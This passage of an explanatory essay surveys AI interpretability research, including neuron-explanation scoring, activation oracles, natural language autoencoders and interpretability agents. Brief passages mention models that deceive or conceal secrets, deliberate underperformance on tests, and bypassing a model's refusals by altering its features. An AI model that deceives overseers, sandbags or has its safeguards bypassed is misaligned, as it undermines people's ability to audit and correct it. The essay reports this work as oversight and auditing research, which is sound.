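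Hewitt and colleagues add one token to a model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that token, with everything else frozen. They train it on prompts that contain the new word, each paired with one answer to imitate and one to avoid. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the first kind of answer from the second. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each request and score them itself, then trained a word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The word should therefore mean "good" by Gemma's own standard. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused because the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of request were 3.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale.

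People did learn from this that the model rates refusals poorly, but they had to read the answers and work out what those answers had in common. The word was a convenient way to produce them.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to help explain newly trained words. The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and then asked Gemma what each word meant. They tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the behaviour followed. On average, the trained words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent. Even the best single-word synonyms closed only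 39 per cent.

Gemma gave one very strange synonym, "lack", for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because no English speaker would understand the request that way.

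So a description can pass this test even if it means nothing to a person or is inaccurate. The description of the "wrong answer" word told the model to be unhelpful, truncate its sentences and perhaps reply with a random word. That raised the wrongness score more than the trained word did, although truncated gibberish is only one way to be wrong. The test measures whether a description controls a model. To find out whether people have acquired the concept, researchers would have to give them the description and ask them to sort new examples.

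Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were also ones people already had. The exception was a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer, a property no reader can see directly. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the trained word and 28 per cent of the time when given only a few examples. The trained word passed a machine's concept from one model to another without any person learning it.

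### The model as teacher

A human chess coach would have noticed which part of the queen sacrifice confused the grandmaster and picked the next puzzle accordingly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should do the same. In agentic interpretability, as the paper calls it, a model helps a person understand it over a long conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and where they are confused. This differs from using interpretability agents, which run experiments on a network, because the model under study does the explaining.

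Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a concept with a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and creates puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. All the paper's examples are hypothetical. Conversation seems likely to help with unnamed concepts, for which the right next example may help more than any definition, but nobody has yet repeated the grandmaster study with conversation and compared the scores.

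Kim and colleagues say the approach may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives the people it teaches, and that methods which inspect the network directly are better suited to high-stakes work. They also suggest a hybrid, in which researchers alter a model's activations while it explains itself, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with changes the researchers had made and could observe.

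Evaluation is difficult even with an honest model. Each person's replies shape the rest of the conversation, so two people will get different explanations, and investigators can't exactly repeat a conversation with the same person. But they can still test people on new problems afterwards, as Schut and colleagues did. A high score would show that people had learned something useful, even from a dishonest model, but not what the model had left out.

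### A concept with an answer key

When researchers claim to have found an unknown concept, they usually have no independent record to check it against. Genomics partly avoids this problem. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a model trained on nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Biologists have worked out, independently of the model, how the species in its training data are related.

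*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, from Goodfire, reports that the model's activations for different species lie along a curved surface, and that distances along it reflect how closely the species are related. A straight line between two points can cut across the bend, just as a tunnel from London to Sydney would be shorter than any route over the ground. An investigator who measured only straight lines could therefore underestimate how far apart two species were.

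The match with the known tree is good evidence that the structure is real and not a pattern the researchers imposed on noise. It's weaker evidence that Evo 2 has a concept of ancestry. Related species have similar DNA, so a model that only recorded the similarity would also place them close together. To test the stronger claim, researchers could move an activation along the surface towards another species and see whether the model's predictions about the next stretch of DNA change to match that species.

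People already have the concept of the tree of life, which makes it useful for checking an interpretability method. If a method recovers known structure that nobody taught the model, people have more reason to believe the method when it finds something unfamiliar. But if the recovered tree placed one bacterium on a different branch from the accepted one, that could be an error or a discovery, and biologists would need new evidence about the bacterium to find out which.

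### Whether models converge

A more hopeful view is that alien concepts will be rare because good models develop similar concepts. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one learned from text and another from images. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that this happens "because they're both shadows of the same world."

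Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. For example, an image model can process a thousand photographs while a language model processes their captions. The test then compares each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the image model's activations with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's. If three of the ten match on average, the score is 0.3, against about 0.01 for random lists. Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances, including those between items that are far apart.

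Larger models can score higher on similarity by luck, because researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with ten layers each have 100 possible pairs, and two with eighty layers each have 6,400, so the best match will tend to look better even if nothing has converged. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the growth with model size then largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry, which compare how far apart items are, but remained in measures of shared neighbours, which compare which items are close together.

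Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the growth disappear when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation, with no shared content behind it.

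Swapping activations between models is a more demanding test than measuring their similarity. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one language model the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They took a second model's activations at the word "France", rotated and rescaled them, and put them in place of the first model's activations at "Germany". The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across twelve models from eight families, such swaps had a median success rate of 41 per cent. Using the first model's own activations instead worked 55 per cent of the time, so activations from another model worked about three-quarters as often. More flexible ways of translating between the models rarely did better than a rotation.

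Trask (2026) responded with a post titled *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. For facts such as capital cities, the result goes well beyond similarity. But people have those concepts too, and language models learn them from much the same web text. Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence. Language models from many companies will answer "serendipity" when asked to pick a word, but the agreement is strongest among heavily post-trained assistants, which suggests that it comes from post-training.

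How a model is trained may also matter more than how strong it is. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, proves that models of a certain type learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. Next-token prediction instead pairs parts of one document, which the paper describes as a remarkably inefficient way to learn that representation. The paper's text model, with 109 million parameters, matched the representations of image models more closely than any language model tested, including some with 72 billion parameters. If this is right, a stronger language model won't necessarily have more standard concepts.

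Even if all models converged on the same concepts, people might not be able to learn them. Gemma and Gemini both treated "lack" as meaning brevity, although people don't use the word that way. Convergence would still save a lot of work, because once someone had decoded a concept in one model, researchers would need only a rotation to find it in the next.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but that superhuman models will widen it because people by definition don't know how to do what those models do. But superhuman ability doesn't always require new concepts. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and has no concepts that a schoolchild lacks. Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power as one source of superhuman play, alongside new reasoning and new knowledge. To the extent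 that a model relies on computing power, there may be no unfamiliar concepts to explain.

### Image models and the primate brain

Vision researchers have tested for drift more directly, by measuring how well image models predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported that the best networks of the time came close to that region's performance. For some years it seemed reasonable to expect that better networks would also be more brain-like.

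*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) found that the trend had reversed. Among the networks it compared, those that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, were worse at predicting recordings from monkeys' IT cortex. The paper suggests that training on internet images may teach networks different visual features from the ones primates use, or that the networks may have become too large and deep to resemble a visual cortex.

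This looks a lot like the fall at the end of Olah's curve, but it measures how closely a network matches the way brains process images, with a monkey's neurons as the standard. A network can depart from that standard while using features that people could easily learn, just as a pathologist can learn to read a stain that no eye evolved to see. However, the result does count against the idea that greater accuracy automatically brings a network's concepts closer to ours.

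*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) may help reconcile the two bodies of evidence. It breaks down the similarities between objects, as represented in 162 vision models, into a small set of dimensions and counts how often each one recurs across models. The common dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what objects are. Models with more of these dimensions better predicted both IT activity and people's judgements of similarity. But neither a model's accuracy nor its size explained which dimensions became common. Convergence and drift can therefore both be real, with models sharing a core of interpretable dimensions and each adding some of its own. A search for alien concepts could start with the dimensions that only one model has, though many of those may be noise.

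## How AI systems write and score explanations

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, a researcher would need 51,200 hours, or about 26 working years, to describe them all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards, has 458,752 neurons and would take 38 working years. Premise 3 is that AI agents can do this work instead. But a person who checked every description by hand would save little time, so most automated methods also calculate a score that estimates how good each description is.

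### Explain, simulate, score

Most later work builds on a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to study the much smaller GPT-2 XL. They ran a large body of text through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then received the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

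To score an explanation, the researchers used GPT-4 again, this time as a simulator. They gave it the explanation and some text, and it guessed the neuron's activation on each token without seeing the real values. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

Suppose the film neuron and its simulator produce these numbers on a five-word text:

| | We | saw | Batman | on | film |
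| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Both rows average 3. Subtracting the average leaves −3, −3, 5, −2, 3 for the real activations and −3, −2, 4, −3, 4 for the simulated ones. Multiplying the two lists together, word by word, and adding up the products gives 53. The squares add up to 56 for the first list and 54 for the second, so the correlation is

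*r* = 53 / √(56 × 54) ≈ 0.96

A perfect simulation would score 1, and guesses unrelated to the neuron would score about 0. The score depends on how closely the two rows rise and fall together, not on their scale, so doubling every simulated number would leave it at 0.96.

Scores also depend on the choice of text, because most neurons are inactive most of the time and a random passage may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages where the neuron fired strongly, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

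A high correlation doesn't show that the model would behave in the same way if the simulated activations replaced the real ones. Bills and colleagues had a second test for this, in which they made the replacement inside GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They compared that with the change from fixing the neuron at its average value:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

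A simulation that predicts no better than the average scores 0. This test took a lot of resources to run, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### What the 2023 scores showed

Most of the scores were low. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The figure of 1.7 per cent in the discussion of Cammarata's essay is based on a lower threshold, about 0.7. In layer 10, the average score was only 0.147, even on the easier mixture of passages.

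In experiments from 2023, more capable explainer models wrote better explanations, though GPT-4's were still worse than people's. Scores dropped sharply as the subject model grew. Automated interpretability therefore keeps pace only if explainers improve faster than their subjects become harder to explain. The experiments can't show whether that will happen, because they covered only small subject models and the tools have changed a great deal since.

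Bills and colleagues also looked for better units than neurons. They started from a random direction in the model's activations, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation, and repeated the process. The resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Some of that improvement was guaranteed because the procedure optimised the directions for the score, and the higher score doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

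In 2024, Transluce published AI-written descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averaged 0.61 on Transluce's automated measure, against 0.55 for descriptions people wrote for a sample of the same neurons. By that measure, AI systems had caught up with people at writing short descriptions. However, the measure may somewhat favour the AI-written descriptions, because a model also did the scoring and might have missed something that a person's description relied on.

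### How a wrong explanation can score well

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, found a neuron in GPT-2 that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't". He was also the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. For this neuron, "fires on 'stop'" would be too broad an explanation. But a simulator that used it to predict where the neuron fires would still score well on the passages where the neuron fires most, because nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't".

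The research group EleutherAI uses this case to distinguish recall from precision. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of the cases it covers in which the neuron fires. "Fires on 'stop'" has high recall and low precision. EleutherAI argues that correlation scores favour recall and so overrate broad explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the OpenAI explanations directly and found high error rates even among those given the highest confidence.

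An explanation could also score well without being useful to people. If GPT-4 wrote an explanation that only GPT-4 could decode, like the "lack" that Gemma and Gemini took to mean brevity, the simulator might still predict the neuron's activations perfectly. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores.

The method also covers only what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same excellent score in either case. The automated description of the "John" neuron missed John for the same reason.

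### Detection, repair and synthesis

Tigges and colleagues gave each of their agent-written neuron descriptions to another model, the judge. The judge had to use the description to pick out passages in which the neuron fires, simulate the neuron's activations well enough to stand in for the real ones, and write new text that makes the neuron fire.

In detection, the judge only has to decide whether the neuron fires somewhere in a passage, not guess a number for every token. EleutherAI had experimented with this kind of test earlier because it is easier for a language model than simulation and works with smaller, faster models, so researchers can try each description on many more passages. Goodfire's judge was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing firing passages from random text.

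This is good evidence that the descriptions identify the right subject, but weaker evidence that they are precise, because random text is an easy comparison. If the true description of a neuron is "Colorado", then "American states" would also separate the passages that activate it from recipes, football reports and computer code. To catch the error, the researchers would need to test passages about Utah or Wyoming, where the neuron should fire if the broad description is right but not if the narrow one is.

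The 95 per cent is less impressive when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of every thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly, and wrongly flag 4,995 of the others. The neuron would fire strongly in fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages. The description would be fine for learning what the neuron responds to, but using it to predict when the neuron fires on ordinary text would produce mostly false alarms.

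The repair test is harder. The researchers remove the neuron, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse, and then put the judge's simulated activations in its place. The simulations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, not of the total. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be reversed, a typical simulation would reverse about 0.006.

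A description has to be fairly precise to pass. "American states" would make the simulated neuron fire on Utah, which would worsen the model's predictions about Utah. Unlike correlation, the test also weights mistakes by how much they affect the model's predictions. But it can be lenient with neurons like Yavuz's, which are nearly constant. A simulator that always gave their usual value would undo almost all the harm of setting them to zero without conveying anything about what they do. The 2023 replacement test avoids this problem because it compares the simulation with the neuron's average value. Goodfire's simulations concern strong activations, where a constant would usually be a poor guess, so the problem is probably smaller there than Yavuz's neurons suggest.

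Repair also doesn't show whether the description explains why the model uses the neuron. If a simulator correctly predicts every activation of the full-stop neuron, GPT-2 will work as before, but we still won't know whether the model used the neuron for capital letters or for counting sentences.

In the synthesis test, the judge writes text intended to make the neuron fire. Its text activated neurons more strongly than anything the researchers had found in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The test guards against coincidental correlations in the corpus. For example, a neuron might seem to respond to Colorado only because the passages that mention Colorado also tend to mention skiing. If the judge writes about Colorado's water law and the neuron fires more strongly than it did on any of those passages, skiing can't be the cause.

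But a description passes the synthesis test if the judge can use it to write just one text that activates the neuron, so the test can't reveal what the description leaves out. A description of the Colorado neuron that omitted its rare "Tornado" mode would still let the judge write such a text. It would probably do well at detection and repair too, since "Tornado" would come up in few of the passages. The omission hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the neuron usually does, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour might need exactly the missing part.

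### From a single guess to an experiment

In 2023, GPT-4 mostly wrote its explanations from data it was given and could not test a neuron on sentences of its own. OpenAI also tried a version in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them, and this raised the scores. The company said it eventually wanted models to form and test hypotheses as a researcher does.

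MAIA was an early agent of this kind that worked on image models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a user asks what a neuron responds to, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, writes the experiments. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit an existing image and log the results. If a neuron fired on photographs of dogs on grass, the agent could generate a dog on a beach and a lawn with no dog. Researchers also built artificial neurons whose function they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions of them to those written by people.

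*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar loop for language models. The system, InterpAgent, mostly studies features from sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. It begins with one or more hypotheses about a feature, usually written from the passages that activate it most. For each hypothesis, the agent writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar prompts that should not. It then runs all 24 through the model and records the activations.

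The agent then gives the hypothesis seven scores. Two are statistics that compare the feature's activations on the two sets of prompts, and one measures how close the hypothesis is in meaning to the activating prompts. The other four rely on a language model's judgement, for instance about which prompts fit the hypothesis. The agent uses the weakest scores to work out what is wrong, then writes new hypotheses. For example, if the judging model can't tell activating prompts from the others, the hypothesis is probably too broad. The loop ends when the best hypothesis stops changing and new prompts reveal no more counterexamples, or when the agent reaches its limit on rounds.

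One feature responded mainly to informal French, but its first description was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", because the original passages showed French speakers discussing computer problems. After the agent tested its own prompts, every leading hypothesis mentioned French. For another feature, the evidence continued to support both "Coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research", so the agent kept both and reported the feature as polysemantic.

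Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also compared initial descriptions with refined ones on a larger scale. A refined description ranked first for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently helps and that more capable models are better at it.

The comparison supports the first conclusion less well than it seems to. Refinement ran for up to four rounds, so as many as four refined descriptions were compared with each original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The rate was close to that with Gemini and Claude, while with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first almost twice as often as chance would predict. Comparing only the original and final descriptions would be fairer.

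The French example is more convincing, and so is a test with a known answer. OpenAI researchers had trained a small transformer to have very few connections, and had identified by hand neurons that help it process Python code. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran their system's feature search on the transformer's neurons, and it found neurons that those researchers had identified.

*NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that one neuron may need several descriptions. Its agents divide the neuron's activating passages into clusters by meaning and then refine an explanation for each cluster. For example, they split one neuron's passages into a cluster about causes and another about the use of prepositions. Goodfire's modes serve a similar purpose but depend mainly on which other neurons are involved. The two methods can disagree when two sets of passages look unrelated but activate the neuron through the same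 other neurons. *NeuronScope* would then count two meanings, while Goodfire might count one function.

### Agents that follow circuits

To explain how a model got from "Boulder" to "Colorado", an agent also has to follow the connections between features. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features active in one run, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. The features usually come from a transcoder, a second model trained to imitate an MLP step using only a few active features at a time. Experts can spend hours using one graph to answer a question about safety.

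In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues give this job to a team of agents. A user asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. Suppose a model has read a short biography and predicted that the person is a nurse. An agent could start at the prediction, follow the strongest arrows backwards and read the label on each feature it reaches. The prediction has a sensible basis if the arrows lead to "hospital" and "patients", but not if they lead to the word "she". The agents can also check the map by strengthening or weakening a feature and seeing whether the output changes.

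Tan and colleagues tested the system on spotting spurious features, extracting a secret word from a model trained to conceal it, and bypassing a model's refusals by altering its features. With no extra training, it did as well as or better than methods designed for each task. Those methods didn't use attribution graphs, so the comparison shows that agents can get something useful from a graph, but not how much an expert would have found in the same one.

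A graph built from a transcoder describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, which may differ from the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the imitation by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, using gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. In the simplest version, if raising a neuron's activation by 1 would raise the score of "Colorado" by 0.2, and its activation is 3, its estimated contribution is 0.6. One backward pass computes the gradients for every neuron. Neuron descriptions from Transluce, where Arora and colleagues work, can serve as labels for such a circuit.

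An agent can also use the descriptions directly. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search use them to pick detectors of harmful text, so no one had to label training examples. They also used neurons to study methods for making models forget hazardous information, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the information instead of removing it.

### Models that read activations

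An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without running experiments. The user copies activations from the model under study, inserts them into the oracle's prompt and asks a question such as "What is the secret word?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier technique called LatentQA to make oracles that can answer a wide range of questions.

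The oracle begins as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, one for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the vectors to the residual stream at the placeholders:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, *v* is the vector from the other model, and ‖ ‖ means length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 250, the software shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. Vectors from different layers can have very different lengths, and rescaling puts them all on the same scale.

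Before training, the oracle interprets these additions poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked the oracle about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone they told the model to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest gave the oracle activations from a stretch of text and asked it to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or after. Examples of this last kind need no human labels, so researchers can generate as many as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an oracle with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

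Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, based on Gemma-2-9B, each model gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another set, Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle got 59 per cent of these right, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier internal method, but prompting the model in the right way worked better than either.

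The oracles had been given activations only from the original models, before anyone taught those models a secret, so they had learned something general about reading activations. Still, 21 per cent is far from dependable. To check that the oracles weren't just recovering the text of the prompt, the researchers taught models facts about invented people and gave the oracles activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. When asked for details such as that person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time.

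### How a reader differs from an agent

An agent like InterpAgent records its hypotheses, the prompts it tried and the resulting activations, so anyone who doubts its conclusion can rerun the prompts. An oracle returns a sentence without evidence, so a sceptic has to test it some other way. (Circuit Oracle, despite its name, is an agent.) An oracle is much easier to use, though, because it needs only one question where an agent may need dozens of model runs, and the user doesn't have to know which neuron to ask about.

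*Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's post about the same research, describes how an oracle might report its own conclusion as the model's belief. For example, a model may have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle reading those activations might draw that conclusion itself. A simple classifier is less likely to do this because it has little ability to reason. Oracles also answer only what people think to ask, whereas a sparse autoencoder is at least meant to list everything in the activation. Each answer also takes more computation than producing the activation did.

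Barez objects in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that such systems are "read-only". He would judge an explanation by whether an expert can use it to spot a mistake and whether a correction based on it works. That requires an agent that forms a hypothesis about the cause, changes the model and checks the result. His paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the whole system. He also describes a compromise, Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoder. It reduces the activations to 16 active concepts and then has to answer from those alone, so a user can at least see which concepts an answer came from.

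Researchers have been improving activation oracles since December 2025. *Building better activation oracles* reports that changes to the training data and the injection method made the oracles noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found the released oracles vague. Transluce's *Research* page includes an August 2026 report on oracles for models with trillions of parameters.

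### Training a reader without an answer key

Training an oracle on questions requires known answers, and nobody knows the right answer to most questions about what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by turning explain, simulate and score into a training method. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

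They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always predicted the mean would score 0. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to summarise the text that led to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

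This reward does not ensure that the descriptions are readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, a problem OpenAI's researchers had checked for in 2023. Starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from normal language kept the text intelligible in practice, though the descriptions sometimes include false details.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test how the change affects the model. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's residual stream.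 The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but that is still evidence that the description had identified something the model was using.

A more practical case comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. These mismatched pairs confirmed the explanation independently of the verbalizer.

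Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to auditing agents, which had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. The agents test the hypotheses they get from the tool, which makes up for some of its unreliability.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes combining the two in a single system. Transluce would train a model on a large collection of experiments on one subject model, give it practice on oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally teach it to answer questions in plain language. The trained model might then be able to answer questions such as whether the subject model deliberately underperforms on some tests, and produce data to support its answers. The plan is from July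 2026, and Steinhardt expects many of its details to change. Since the experiments all concern one subject model, Transluce may have to repeat many of them whenever a new model comes out.

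## How far automated explanations can be trusted

Premise 3 requires AI-written explanations to be correct as well as plentiful. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents' explanations were correct. The hard part was deciding what to compare them with, since nobody has a list of the correct explanations for a trained language model.

### Published answers as the answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used human experts' explanations to evaluate an agent they built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. They gave the agent six circuits that other researchers had already found and explained. One circuit picks the right name after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Most of the circuits' components are attention heads, the units that share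 the work of an attention step.

For each part, the agent looked at where the head attends and which next words its output favours. It then proposed several hypotheses and tested them, partly on sentences it wrote, using about 14 tool calls per part. Claude grouped parts that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5, acting as judge, then matched each description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

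The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it seldom agreed with them completely. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass, without further experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the comparison couldn't detect what they added.

The comparison is doubtful, partly because an agent could lose marks for an accurate description if the published label is wrong. In the small model Pythia-160M, one head's published label is "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. There are also few answers to choose from. The circuit for years has only two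 groups of parts, so a judge matching descriptions at random would be right about half the time.

Claude may also have memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the circuit for names, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each group does, without running any experiments. GPT-5 could recall the circuit too. The agent's work showed no sign of this, since the agent never mentioned recognising the task and mostly didn't use the published terms.

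The researchers blended the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether it was using its experiments at all. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent wasn't simply reciting from memory. Accuracy may have held steady before that because the agent was relying on memory, or because it could still find a pattern in the noisy results.

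### Exchanging parts that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. Some of a head's weights determine where it attends, and the rest determine what it copies from there. The researchers exchange each kind separately and measure how much the next-token probabilities change:

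distance = ½ (√*D*₁ + √*D*₂)

*D*₁ is the change after exchanging the "where" weights, and *D*₂ is the change after exchanging the "what" weights. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical.

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. For each head, let *w* be its average distance to the others in its group and *n* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*n* − *w*) divided by the larger of *w* and *n*. A head with *w* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.4 scores 0.5, and one with *w* = 0.4 and *n* = 0.2 scores −0.5. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

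On the five circuits tested this way, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average was above the random score and below the experts' on every circuit. A researcher who has run an agent several times could use the score to choose the most coherent result.

However, the test checks only the groups, so an agent that grouped three heads correctly but described their job wrongly would not lose any points. The experts' score of 0.02 on a circuit that names the colours of objects also shows how weak a published grouping can be.

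### Networks with a known program

Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable answers in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) by using networks for which a correct answer exists. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made by compiling short programs into weights and then retraining the networks to make the weights look more natural. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One part of the network marks each x and another averages the marks. Agents are much less likely to have read about these circuits than about the famous ones.

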